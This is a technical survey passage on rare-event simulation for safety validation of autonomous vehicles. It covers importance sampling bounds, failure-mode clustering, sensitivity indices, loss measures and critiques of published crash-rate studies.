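Orthogonal monotonicity is plausible for a car that follows another, because harder braking by the car in front usually makes a crash more likely. Arief and colleagues support it with plots that each vary two of the first five inputs and hold the rest of the 15 fixed. The plots look monotone, but they cover only a small part of the input space. The assumption may also fail because hard braking early in the run slows both cars, which could make hard braking later less dangerous.

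Backup systems, such as the radar that takes over above 5.01, violate the assumption. If an engineer sees that car pass safely at an error of 6, the method treats every error from 0 to 6 as safe. The resulting upper bound is about one in a billion, a fifteenth of the true value. A failing run in the training data would show that the assumption is false, but 100 runs from a normal proposal centred at 5 would miss the narrow strip two times in three.

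Learned perception probably often violates the monotonicity assumption. A network may miss a pedestrian against one background but detect the same pedestrian against a darker one, so no brightness setting is "more extreme" than another in the sense the assumption requires. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover such systems. They suggest training a transformation of the inputs that makes the failures monotone, but one would then have to show that the transformation has this property.

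The definition also applies to only one corner of the space, where every input is positive. If failures occur in several directions, the method can treat each combination of signs separately, but 15 inputs have 32,768 combinations. Boxes become less useful as inputs are added. A safe run at one standard deviation on every input proves 68% of one corner safe with one input, but 0.3% with 15. In the theorem that limits how far the outer approximation can extend, one error term shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d) for n runs and d inputs, so halving it with 15 inputs takes about 33,000 times as many runs.

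The second assumption, light tails, requires the probability of large values to fall at least exponentially. Normal distributions and mixtures of them meet this requirement, so the glare example from earlier does too, provided that the engineer has included glare in P₀. If sensor errors have heavier tails, a single component placed at the edge of the failure region would control the weights poorly. The search for dominating points also needs a formula for the base distribution's cumulant generating function, which the neural traffic models do not provide. Arief and colleagues propose fitting a mixture of normal distributions instead, but any error in the fit would change p.

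### Finite-sample bounds for importance sampling

A different kind of guarantee makes no assumption about the shape of the failure region. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound on p that holds for any number of runs, rather than only in the limit of very many. With confidence 1 − β,

p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

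where p̂ is the importance sampling estimate from N runs, V is the sample variance of the scores and W is the largest weight that any run can have. The result adapts an existing inequality for averages of variables between 0 and 1, by dividing every score by W.

The bound assumes independent runs from a proposal fixed in advance, computable densities for both P₀ and the proposal, and a known maximum weight. A defensive mixture that draws a share s of its runs from P₀ limits that weight to 1/s.

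Dietrich and colleagues apply it to starting conditions that a simplified model classifies as safe. In their cruise control example, the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared in the simplified model but only at 3 in the more realistic simulator. They first train a Gaussian process to predict which starting conditions lead to a collision within ten seconds. The algorithm then encloses the predicted failures in a simple shape and mixes uniform draws from this shape with draws from P₀. The gap between the bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly as 1/N, compared with about 1/√N for a standard bound based on crude Monte Carlo.

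The faster rate helps less when failures are very rare, because the last term of the formula does not depend on p or on the variance. In the example of the car with needless braking, suppose 10% of 1,000 runs come from P₀ and the rest come from the proposal centred at 5. The estimate would almost always be about 2.9 in ten million, which is far too low. The bound at 95% confidence would be 8.6%. Unlike the ordinary error bars, this bound is correct, but it is too loose to certify a car.

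Bringing the last term down to 2.87 in ten million would take about 300 million runs with this mixture. Drawing half the runs from P₀ would reduce that to 60 million. Even with that share, the last term alone is larger than crude Monte Carlo's whole margin of error until there are enough runs for crude Monte Carlo to produce about 110 failures. With that many runs, crude Monte Carlo already has a relative error of about 10%.

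A better inequality could improve the constants but not remove the problem. Suppose all possible runs are divided into a million cells, each with probability one in a million under P₀, and every failure lies in one unknown cell. The proposal's cell probabilities sum to one, so it must give at least one cell a probability of no more than one in a million. If the failures are in that cell, it takes about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one, the same as with crude Monte Carlo. Choosing each test based on earlier results hardly helps, because every result before the first failure is a pass, and checking the cells one by one could take a million runs.

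An engineer can avoid this limit only by knowing something about the system, such as that a safety measure reliably falls as the system approaches failure, that the inputs are monotone, or what the network's weights are. Any guarantee based on far fewer than 1/p runs is therefore only as reliable as that knowledge.

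## Failure scenarios and the severity of their consequences

A failure probability shows how often a car will crash, but not what engineers should repair or how much harm the crashes will do. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) argues that engineers and policy-makers also need to know the failure modes and their likelihoods, so they can decide which modes deserve more work and estimate the risk of deployment. They can get much of this information from the weighted runs used to estimate p, without further simulation.

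### From weighted runs to a list

Engineers can turn failing runs into a short list in four steps:

1. Describe each failing run by a few features, such as where the other car came from and when braking began.
2. Group runs with similar features into modes.
3. Add up the weights in each mode to estimate its probability.
4. Choose one run to represent each mode.

For mode m, step 3 gives

p̂ₘ = (1/N) × (sum of w(Xᵢ) over the failing runs in mode m)

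where N counts all the runs, including the safe ones. Every failing run belongs to exactly one mode, so the mode probabilities add up to p̂. After subset simulation or splitting, the final failing runs all carry the same weight, and counting them is enough.

The car that crashes when the error is 5 or more, or −4 or less, has two failure modes. Needless braking accounts for 99% of the crashes, and late braking accounts for the rest.

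The usual representative of a mode is its most likely failure. It may not be the run with the largest weight, because the weight also depends on how often the proposal produces that run. For the car, the representatives are X = −4 and X = 5.

Both crashes are the mildest in their modes because they lie exactly on the failure boundary. With many inputs, the most likely failure is also atypical. If the simulator has 299 other inputs that don't affect the crash, the most likely crash has all of them at zero, so an engineer who replays it sees a drive with no other noise. It helps to replay a few more runs from each mode, drawn in proportion to their weights.

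The estimated probability of a failure mode is imprecise when the mode contains only a few runs. Four runs of equal weight, for example, give a relative error of about 50%. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) addresses this by training a normalizing flow on the failures that splitting finds. The flow generates more failures of the same kinds, and engineers can weight them using its exact density.

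### How grouping changes the list

The choice of features determines which runs look alike. Delecki and colleagues grouped the failures from their diffusion model by the disturbances that caused them, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The pendulum's failures formed two groups, one for a steady push in each direction. The lunar lander's failures also formed two groups, corresponding to constant errors in its measured position and orientation. The failures in the intersection and F-16 systems did not form separate groups.

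*Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing autonomous cars, converts each failure into a sequence of events between the two vehicles and clusters the sequences. It first removes near-duplicates, which makes sense for counting distinct failures. But in a weighted sample, deleting a duplicate also deletes its weight and lowers the estimated failure probability p, so that weight has to be added to the run that remains.

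A third option is to group runs by outcome. *Automated Failure-Mode Clustering and Labeling for Informed Car-To-Driver Handover in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) clusters simulated runs by their reward, a score for how well each run went. This separates mild outcomes from severe ones but can group crashes that have unrelated causes.

The number of groups also affects the ranking. Suppose one failure mode has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in 100,000. If a finer grouping splits the first into 20 equal parts, each part has a probability of 5 in a million, so the second mode now ranks first, although the total probability is unchanged. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) notes that no single grouping is correct and that different methods can reveal different aspects of the same data. A ranking is therefore more trustworthy if it holds under both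 coarser and finer groupings.

The same paper uses a vision-language model to explain the failures and warns that the explanations can be plausible but wrong. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (Corso, 2021) generates descriptions that engineers can test, each written as a signal temporal logic formula about the disturbances. A search procedure improves each formula until disturbances that satisfy it produce failures.

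### Which inputs drive failure

When a run has dozens of inputs, sensitivity indices can show which of them matter. For a group of inputs u, the index is

S(u) = variance of P(failure | inputs in u) / (p(1−p))

It is 0 if knowing those inputs reveals nothing about whether the run will fail, and 1 for all the inputs together.

Assessing the influence of each input separately works badly for rare failures. Suppose a system fails only when two independent faults coincide, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The first-order sensitivity index for each fault is only about 0.001, although the failure requires both.

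Shapley effects, which come from game theory, solve this by dividing the credit among the inputs. An input's effect is the rise in S when that input is added, averaged over all orders in which the inputs can be added one at a time. The effects sum to 1, and in this example each fault's effect is one half.

Existing estimators for rare failures typically handle fewer than ten inputs. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, extend the approach to 30 inputs using only a sample of failing runs. By Bayes' theorem,

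P(failure | inputs in u) = p × g(u) / P₀(u)

where g(u) is the density of those inputs among failing runs and P₀(u) is their density in normal operation. Substituting this into the index gives

S(u) = (p / (1−p)) × (average of g(u)/P₀(u) over failing runs − 1)

If an input has the same distribution in failing runs as in normal operation, the ratio is 1 and the index is 0.

The method fits g to half of the failing runs and averages the ratio over the other half. It repeats this for the groups of inputs that arise in a set of random orders. Thirty inputs form about a billion groups, but 100 random orders require only 2,900 indices. The sample must follow the failure distribution, so an engineer whose runs come from importance sampling would first have to resample them in proportion to their weights.

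Monteiro and colleagues tested the method on a sum of 30 correlated inputs that exceeds its limit about once in 1,000 runs. With 5,000 failing runs and a mixture of five normal distributions for g, the calculation took about 1.5 hours on a desktop computer and identified the main inputs. Normalizing flows took 26 hours and had difficulty with the largest effects.

The second test was less successful. It used a forest fire model with ten inputs, including wind speed and fuel moisture. Failure meant the fire spread faster than 60 centimetres per second. Three ways of fitting g agreed with one another but not with the reference values. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that all three may have had the same error, or that the 200 random orders were a poor sample.

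Their error bound cannot detect a shared mistake of this kind. With M random orders and confidence 1 − δ, the margin is

ε = r × √(ln(2/δ) / (2M))

where r is the range of the recorded rises. The margin covers the distance to the method's own average result, which differs from the true effect if g is wrong.

In a third test, with 20 inputs and a failure probability near 1 in 100,000, Monteiro and colleagues calculated the inputs' effects at every round of adaptive importance sampling. One input dominated the first rounds but had no influence by the last, while two inputs that the model multiplies together became steadily more important. A ranking of inputs based on near misses can therefore differ from one based on failures.

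Shapley effects can also assign importance to a harmless input that is correlated with a harmful one, so an engineer should change the suspected input in the simulator before paying for a repair.

### Measures of loss

Let L(x) be the loss from run x, in money, injuries or another unit, with L = 0 for safe runs. Three measures are common:

- Expected loss is the average of L in normal operation.
- The exceedance probability is the probability that L is at least some level ℓ.
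- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction β of runs, as *Optimizing tail risks using an importance sampling based extrapolation for heavy-tailed objectives* (2020) defines it.

The same weighted runs give all three measures. Expected loss is the sum of w(Xᵢ) × L(Xᵢ) divided by N. The exceedance probability is the sum of the weights of runs with L ≥ ℓ, divided by N. CVaR is the weighted average loss of the worst runs, taken from the highest loss down until their weights total βN. Usually only part of the last run's weight is needed to reach βN, and only that part counts in the average.

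Suppose a system has one failure mode with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a loss of 1, and another with a probability of 1 in a million and a loss of 1,000.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Failure probability | 1.01 in 10,000 |
| Expected loss | 0.0011 |
| Probability of a loss of at least 10 | 1 in a million |
| CVaR, worst 1 in 1,000 runs | 1.1 |
| CVaR, worst 1 in 10,000 runs | 11 |
| CVaR, worst 1 in 100,000 runs | 101 |
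| CVaR, worst 1 in a million runs | 1,000 |

The rarer mode causes about 1% of the failures but contributes 0.001 to the expected loss, ten times as much as the common mode. It contributes more than the common mode as long as its loss is above 100, yet ranking by probability alone would put it last. The handover method described above calculates severity only for clusters whose probability is high enough. That may be suitable for warning a driver, but a cut-off at 1 in 100,000 would leave out 91% of the expected loss here.

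CVaR adds information beyond the expected loss only when β is smaller than p. With a larger β, the worst fraction β of runs includes safe runs, and CVaR equals the expected loss divided by β. At the 5% level common in finance, CVaR would be 0.022 in this example.

### Why a proposal tuned for p can serve badly

The failure distribution, which Corso and colleagues identify as the best proposal for estimating p, samples failures in proportion to their probability, so on average only one run in 101 comes from the severe mode. With 100 runs, there is a 37% chance that none do. In that case the estimate of expected loss is too low by a factor of 11, even though the estimate of p is exact.

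The best proposal for estimating expected loss is proportional to P₀(x) × L(x), and it samples the severe mode with probability 10/11. The table compares the two ideal proposals with crude Monte Carlo and with an even split between the modes.

| Proposal | Share of runs from the severe mode | Runs for 10% error in p | Runs for 10% error in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 0.0001% | 990,000 | 83 million |
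| Ideal for p | 1% | 1 | 8,200 |
| Even split | 50% | 96 | 67 |
| Ideal for expected loss | 91% | 980 | 1 |

The even split is a good compromise, but it requires knowing that the severe mode exists. An engineer can adapt the cross-entropy method to estimate expected loss by multiplying each run's weight by its loss when refitting the sampling distribution, but this helps only once a batch contains a severe failure.

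*Efficient Black-Box Importance Sampling for VaR and CVaR Estimation* (Deo and Murthy, 2021) automates the choice of proposal distribution when the loss is a black box. The method learns how the inputs are distributed in runs with moderately high losses, then reproduces that pattern farther out, where losses are higher. On a logarithmic scale, the variance reduction approaches the best possible as losses become rarer. The method depends on large losses arising in much the same way as moderate ones. If a loss of 1,000 has a different cause from a loss of 1, runs with small losses are little help in choosing where to sample.

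### Modelling severity

For road vehicles, the simplest measure of severity is the closing speed at impact. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses closing speed to calculate the expected loss, CVaR and worst case from simulated failures. It cites research by Richards that found closing speed effective at predicting whether a pedestrian dies.

Closing speed doesn't account for the masses of two colliding vehicles. Many injury studies use delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the crash. If a 1.5-tonne car and a 15-tonne truck collide at a closing speed of 55 km/h and lock together, the car's velocity changes by 50 km/h and the truck's by 5 km/h. Moss and colleagues also describe a model that converts delta-V into expected compensation, including medical costs and lost earnings. Other fields need other measures, such as the size of a blackout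 or how low a patient's blood sugar falls.

An injury curve converts speed into a probability of harm. A common form is the logistic curve. With illustrative numbers for a pedestrian hit at v kilometres per hour,

probability of death = 1 / (1 + exp(7 − 0.09v))

The curve gives a risk of death of 1.3% at 30 kilometres per hour, 7.6% at 50 and 33% at 70. Engineers should apply the curve to each run before averaging. If half the crashes in a failure mode happen at 30 and half at 70, the average risk of death is 17%, more than twice the 7.6% risk at the average speed of 50.

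Such curves are uncertain for several reasons. Deaths at low speed are rare, so even 200 recorded impacts at 30 kilometres per hour would include only about three deaths, and the estimated risk would have a relative error of about 60%. Crash records tend to omit minor collisions. If the records include every death but only half of the survivors, the fitted odds of death double at every speed, and the estimated risk of death at 50 kilometres per hour rises from 7.6% to 14%. A single curve also averages over people of different ages and vehicles of different shapes.

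The simulator also adds error. If it overestimates impact speed by 5 km/h, the calculated risk of death for an impact at 50 km/h rises by about half. These errors are still smaller than the nearly tenfold change in p caused by a 10% error in the standard deviation. They matter most when two failure modes have similar expected losses, because a different curve could then reverse their ranking.

### After a repair

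Repairing the worst failure mode can make another mode more likely, so subtracting the repaired mode's probability from p can underestimate the remaining risk. Suppose engineers stop the car's needless braking by making the software slower to brake, and as a side effect the car now crashes at an error of 4.5 instead of 5. Subtraction gives a crash probability of 2.87 in ten million, but the true value is 3.4 in a million, about 12 times higher.

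Rerunning the old failures would not reveal this. The runs that crashed at −4 and below would now pass, those at 5 and above would still fail, and the list contains no runs between 4.5 and 5. Rerunning old failures can check whether a repair worked, but it cannot detect new failures that the repair caused. For the same reason, Norden and colleagues warn that testing on a fixed set of scenarios leads to overfitting and false confidence, and they want tests that adapt as the software changes.

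Engineers need fresh runs for the new estimate, because they may have tuned the repair to the old ones, but they can draw the fresh runs from the old proposal. In the example, 980 new runs from the equal mixture centred at 5 and −4 would estimate the new crash probability to within about 11%, since half of them have errors near 5. If the repair created failures far from both centres, the old proposal would probably miss them, so engineers also need to search for failures again.

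Software changes often, and repeating the search for failures after each change takes a lot of computation. Corso's thesis reduces this computation by reusing value functions from earlier versions of the system. These functions predict how dangerous each state is, and a neural network learns how much to rely on each function. In his tests on grid worlds and driving scenarios, this method transferred knowledge between tasks better than the baselines did.

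## Autonomous vehicles

Some of the earliest studies to use importance sampling for automated cars covered a single manoeuvre. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) estimated how often an automated car would hit a slower driver who changes lanes in front of it. Later studies simulated highways and small towns, and one from October 2026 estimates the crash rate of a complete driving program.

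### Unsafe lane changes

The data came from a project in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which cameras on 98 cars recorded 403,581 lane changes. In about 174,000 of them, the car behind was closing in. Zhao and colleagues described each of these by the speed of the car changing lanes, the gap between the two cars and the time to collision, all taken at the moment the first car crosses the lane marking. Everything afterwards follows fixed rules: the driver changing lanes holds a constant speed, and the automated car behind, which has no learned component, uses adaptive cruise control and emergency brakes modelled on a 2011 Volvo.

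The method alters only the gap and the time to collision. Zhao and colleagues worked with the inverse of each, which puts dangerous lane changes in the upper tail. The inverse time to collision y roughly follows an exponential distribution with mean λ. The proposal is an exponential distribution with a different mean λ′, which gives the weight a factor of

(λ′/λ) × exp(−y × (1/λ − 1/λ′))

The gap contributes a second factor. The other driver's speed keeps its natural distribution, so it adds no factor. The product of the two factors corrects for the altered lane changes exactly as in the braking example. The cross-entropy method chose the new means. For crashes, it changed the time to collision but barely changed the gap, because the emergency brakes respond to time to collision.

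The table gives the distance needed for a margin of 20% at 80% confidence, which corresponds to a relative error of about 16%. A conflict occurs when the car enters the zone from 4 feet ahead of the other vehicle to 30 feet behind it.

| Event | Ordinary driving | Accelerated test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 |
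| Moderate or worse injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 |

These ratios are much larger than the gain from importance sampling. The conflict estimate took 364 simulated lane changes, against 5,900 with crude Monte Carlo, so importance sampling cut the number of simulations by a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from leaving out the driving between lane changes, which crude Monte Carlo can also do. A car meets a closing lane change every 7.64 miles on average, but each simulated one covers only about 70 metres.

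The crash figure implies about one such crash per 1.1 million miles for the modelled car. It assumes that the other driver never reacts, and it also depends on the proposal distribution. Zhao and colleagues fitted the inverse gap with a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution but sampled it from an exponential one, which has a lighter tail. They excluded gaps below 10 centimetres, so no importance weight can be infinite. A very close cut-in could still have an enormous weight, and a moderate number of runs would probably include no such cut-in.

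### The 2018 highway study

O'Kelly and colleagues increased the number of random inputs from three to several hundred. They simulated six vehicles on a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. One was the car under test, and the other five imitated drivers from traffic recordings of the same road.

To build these drivers, they trained a network to drive while a second network learned to distinguish its actions from recorded ones. They repeated this to get several drivers and treated the spread of their network weights as a distribution of driving styles. Each run draws 404 weights from this distribution, plus each vehicle's position along the road, position within the lane, angle and speed, for a total of 428 numbers, which the paper rounds to about 500. All six vehicles start within 40 metres of one another along the road, at 10 to 20 metres per second.

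O'Kelly and colleagues tested two learned driving policies. One relies mainly on lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. The other takes a rendered camera image along with the lidar readings and outputs driving commands directly. Simulations with the camera policy ran about 15 times slower.

The safety measure is the smallest time to collision in a run, with thresholds between 0.14 and 0.25 seconds. These thresholds do not neatly separate crashes from near misses, because the simulator measures from the centre of the car and stops at the first contact. If the front bumper is 2.3 metres ahead of the centre, a frontal collision counts as dangerous at the 0.14-second threshold only when the closing speed exceeds about 59 kilometres per hour. Sideswipes, which made up many of the dangerous runs, count more easily because the side of a car is closer to its centre. The estimates are therefore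 probabilities of a dangerous event per run, not crash rates.

The table gives them per million runs, with standard errors. Each middle column uses 100,000 runs for the lidar policy and 50,000 for the camera policy.

| Policy and threshold | Cross-entropy | Crude Monte Carlo | Crude, 1.3 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, 0.14 s | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 |
| Lidar, 0.15 s | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 | 81 ± 8 |
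| Lidar, 0.19 s | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,330 ± 32 |
| Lidar, 0.20 s | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| Camera, 0.22 s | 59 ± 18 | 113 ± 46 | – |
| Camera, 0.23 s | 130 ± 29 | 206 ± 62 | – |
| Camera, 0.24 s | 190 ± 31 | 432 ± 90 | – |
| Camera, 0.25 s | 452 ± 135 | 675 ± 113 | – |

The paper's caption attributes the camera results to the lidar policy, but its text makes clear which policy they belong to.

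### How much the highway study gained

O'Kelly and colleagues claim an acceleration of 2 to 20 times, but this refers to the number of dangerous runs, and precision improved by less. With the long crude Monte Carlo run as the reference, the cross-entropy method reduced the variance for the lidar policy by at most a factor of 3.6, at the 0.15-second threshold, and did not reduce it at 0.20 seconds. For the camera policy, the factor is three to four at the lower three thresholds, if the cross-entropy estimates are right. At 0.25 seconds, crude Monte Carlo had the smaller standard error.

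The search for a proposal also takes runs. For the lidar policy, it took 500,000 (100 rounds of 5,000), five times as many as the estimate itself. Crude Monte Carlo with all 600,000 runs would have been more precise at every threshold in the table. O'Kelly and colleagues used the lidar policy partly to choose settings, which they then reused for the camera policy with a search of only 20,000 runs. Counting that search leaves a two- to threefold gain at the lower thresholds. Their larger figure, a speedup of 10 to 300 times over road testing for each processor, comes in large part from simulations that run faster than real time.

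The gain should grow as failures become rarer. The camera results raise a more serious doubt, because all four cross-entropy estimates are lower than the crude ones, by 1.1, 1.1, 2.5 and 1.3 combined standard errors.

Every run that counts as dangerous at 0.22 seconds also counts at 0.23, 0.24 and 0.25, so a shortfall at one threshold carries over to the next. The four low estimates are therefore not independent warnings. Subtracting neighbouring rows shows that most of the disagreement comes from runs between 0.23 and 0.24 seconds, where crude Monte Carlo gives 226 dangerous runs per million and the cross-entropy method gives 60. Between 0.24 and 0.25 seconds, the two nearly agree, at 243 and 262.

 

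Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the crude and cross-entropy estimates. The crude standard errors imply that about 23 runs fell below 0.24 seconds, but there should have been about ten if the cross-entropy estimate were right. Even allowing for that estimate's standard error, a count of 23 would occur only once or twice in a thousand repetitions. Choosing the worst of four thresholds weakens this evidence somewhat, but the lidar policy shows the same pattern. Three of its four cross-entropy estimates are below those from the long crude run, and the one at 0.19 seconds is low by 2.5 combined standard errors.

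The most likely explanation is that the proposal rarely produces some kinds of dangerous run, which carry large weights when they occur. The standard error for the camera policy more than quadruples between 0.24 and 0.25 seconds, as it would if a few heavily weighted runs had landed in that range. For the lidar policy, O'Kelly and colleagues also fitted the proposal at 0.14 seconds but used it at looser thresholds, where different runs matter. The errors are no more than about a factor of two, but they make the policies look safer than they are, and the reported standard errors are too small to reflect them.

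The proposal was more clearly useful for diagnosis. It boxed in the tested car, made the vehicles behind it 20% faster, and favored drivers who changed lanes and braked hard more often. An engineer could start looking for faults under these conditions even if the estimated probability were off by half.

### Altering only the critical moments

O'Kelly and colleagues altered the starting positions and the driving styles for a whole run. Feng and colleagues instead leave traffic alone until a dangerous manoeuvre becomes possible. They call the result the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment. Liu and colleagues describe the procedure, which the simulator repeats at every time step:

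1. For each manoeuvre open to each nearby vehicle, multiply its natural probability by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash with the tested car.
2. Add up these products for each vehicle. If every total is zero, all vehicles drive naturally.
3. Otherwise, select the vehicle with the highest total. Draw its manoeuvre from a mixture of natural driving and a distribution proportional to the products from step 1.
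4. Let all the other vehicles drive naturally.

The products in step 1 approximate the ideal proposal for sequences of disturbances. The exact danger is unknown, so the simulator predicts it by replacing the tested car with a model of a human driver.

The weight is again a product over time steps, but behaviour sampled from its natural distribution contributes a factor of 1, so only the selected vehicle's manoeuvres at critical moments change the weight. Suppose this vehicle would naturally cut in with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the mixture takes half its probability from each part. The vehicle then cuts in about half the time. A cut-in multiplies the weight by about 0.0002, and any other manoeuvre multiplies it by about 2. Averaging the weighted results over many runs recovers the natural crash rate.

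Feng and colleagues report that such sparse changes speed up testing by several orders of magnitude in simulated highway driving. The strength of the changes in the newer version is unclear, because Liu and colleagues describe a weighted average but print a formula that contains only the dangerous part, multiplied by 3,000. The probabilities in that formula would not add up to one.

The method works best when the tested car fails in situations that would be dangerous for a human driver. If its software brakes for no reason on an empty road, step 1 finds nothing critical beforehand, and the failure occurs no more often than in ordinary simulation. The estimate remains unbiased, but for such failures it is no better than crude Monte Carlo.

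### The curse of rarity and dense reinforcement learning

Long drives cause a further problem because a few late crashes can dominate the estimate. A run that passes 19 critical moments without a cut-in and crashes after one at the 20th has a weight of 2¹⁹ × 0.0002, or about 105, while a run that crashes at the first critical moment has a weight of 0.0002. The simulator should therefore intervene strongly at some moments and hardly at all at others.

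Learning when to intervene is hard because so few moments matter. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) use "curse of rarity" to mean the rarity of safety-critical events in spaces with many variables. Engineers can manage rare failures when a system has few inputs, as the braking example shows, and can manage many inputs when failures are common. When failures are rare and there are many inputs, they have few examples to learn from and too large a space to search without them.

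In an earlier version, Liu and Feng (2022) called the curse of rarity the root cause of driving software's difficulty with unusual situations, and extended the argument to aerospace and medical diagnosis. Rarity has been a bigger obstacle to measurement than to deployment. Liu and colleagues report that Waymo had opened its robotaxi service to the public in ten American cities by early 2026.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Feng, Liu and others, addresses the learning problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the result of a run adjusts the probability of every action in it. If a run has 1,000 steps and only five affect whether the car crashes, the other 995 add noise. Dense reinforcement learning deletes those uncritical steps and trains the network on the critical ones, joined together. The trained network sets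 how likely the selected vehicle is to make the dangerous manoeuvre at each critical moment. As before, the weights correct for this change in probability.

The *Nature* paper describes tests of a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, with simulated vehicles around it. It reports that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in natural traffic. This speedup applies to crashes with other vehicles when the simulator can detect in advance that a crash is possible. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to environments that adapt to the car under test.

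### A crash rate for an open-source driving program

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source program for driving without human supervision. In a two-part assessment, they tested what they call behavioral safety, meaning whether a car that works as designed also makes safe decisions in traffic.

The first is a Behavioral Competency Test, which Liu and colleagues called a Driver Licensing Test in a 2025 version. It covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. For each skill, the testers choose cases of low, medium and high risk and run each case three times. A system fails a skill if it collides even once. Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. It had no collisions in the 36 cut-in cases, but it collided in 79% of cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk and 71% of cases where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its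 lane.

The testers deliberately chose more of the difficult cases, so these percentages are not failure probabilities. The 95% confidence attached to a pass depends on a strong assumption by Liu and colleagues that the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case is zero. They also leave out trivial cases, where the car needs to do little or nothing, although they cite research finding that over 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes happen in unremarkable conditions.

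The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, does estimate a probability. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town, which has six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The simulator altered the surrounding traffic at critical moments and weighted the crashes to correct for those changes. The test took 936 hours of computing on several 36-core machines and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan, who have about 3 per million miles.

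A gap that large would remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong, but the exact factor means little. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all other road users, so the crash rate leaves out perception errors and probably understates the danger. The simulation also counts contacts below 5 miles per hour, which crash records often omit, and this raises its crash rate relative to those records.

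Autoware also crashes too often to show how well the method would work on a safe car. At Autoware's crash rate, crude Monte Carlo would need about 33,000 miles to reach a relative error of 10%. For a car as safe as the average Michigan driver, it would need about 33 million miles, and the lower failure rate would make the importance weights much less stable.

During the laps, the testers found faults that they had not looked for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path and then stayed stuck. Its developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware also did not yield to aggressive drivers when it had the right of way. In addition, it stopped in an intersection for a car facing a red light, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights.

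Tests on the real track were much smaller. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed all ten of its cases, in which robotic platforms carried a dummy car or a dummy child. If those cases had been random draws from one scenario, ten passes would show only that the failure probability was below 26% at 95% confidence. A Lincoln running Autoware drove several laps among simulated vehicles and crashed in various ways, as in the simulation, but Liu and colleagues did not estimate a crash rate from those crashes.

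### Checks against road data

The closest match so far between simulated and recorded crash rates is for human drivers. They crash 2.93 times per million miles in the simulated Mcity, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. This agreement results largely from tuning the simulation, as it did for the Ann Arbor roundabout that Yan and colleagues modelled.

Autoware's disadvantage also depends on the benchmark. The real crash rate at that roundabout is about 65 times the Michigan average, so a small town full of intersections and roundabouts might have far more crashes per mile than Michigan as a whole. Autoware's disadvantage relative to human drivers there would then be smaller than a factor of 1,000.

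Peng and colleagues compare two other features of simulated crashes with real ones, the mix of crash types and the way drivers brake before impact. Their generator, CrashSim, came closer to the real data than two competitors did. They used it to build more than 4,000 crashes and near misses, which distinguished between five driving programs more clearly than ordinary traffic did. These results are good evidence that the scenarios are realistic, but crashes are overrepresented by design, so the set can't be used to estimate a crash rate.

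None of these studies compares an autonomous car's simulated crash rate with its crash rate on the road, although the road data exist. Jang uses reports to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to count 648 crashes of Waymo cars over about 116 million miles. That is 5.6 crashes per million miles, with a relative error of about 4% from chance alone.

A useful check would be to simulate the same software on the same kinds of road and predict the crash rate before comparing it with the reported one. The simulation would have to count the same events as the reports, which include minor contacts that other drivers caused. Agreement on minor crashes would not prove that the simulation predicts fatal ones accurately, but a large disagreement would show an error in the traffic model, the sensor model or the sampling.

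### What standards and regulators ask for

Most vehicle rules require a car to pass specified tests, although Zhao and colleagues point out that manufacturers can tune their cars to the tests. Broader requirements for automated driving also include documents and audits, and estimated failure probabilities serve at most as supporting evidence.

The international standard ISO 34502 sets out a framework for scenario-based testing. Liu and colleagues explain that it concerns the safety of the intended functionality, which covers hazards that arise from the limits of a design rather than from a broken part. As evidence, the standard calls for a reasoned choice of critical scenarios and the car's results in them. An estimate of how often each scenario occurs can help with that choice, but the standard does not set a maximum acceptable crash probability.

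UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021 for automated lane keeping, requires a system to avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver could prevent. Approval authorities audit the manufacturer's safety documents and run physical tests. For a car that cuts in, the 2021 text draws a fixed line. The system must avoid the collision if the time to collision, in seconds, exceeds

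closing speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35

with the closing speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds. A manufacturer can include simulations in its evidence if it validates them, but a low estimated crash rate does not excuse a failure on the safe side of that line.

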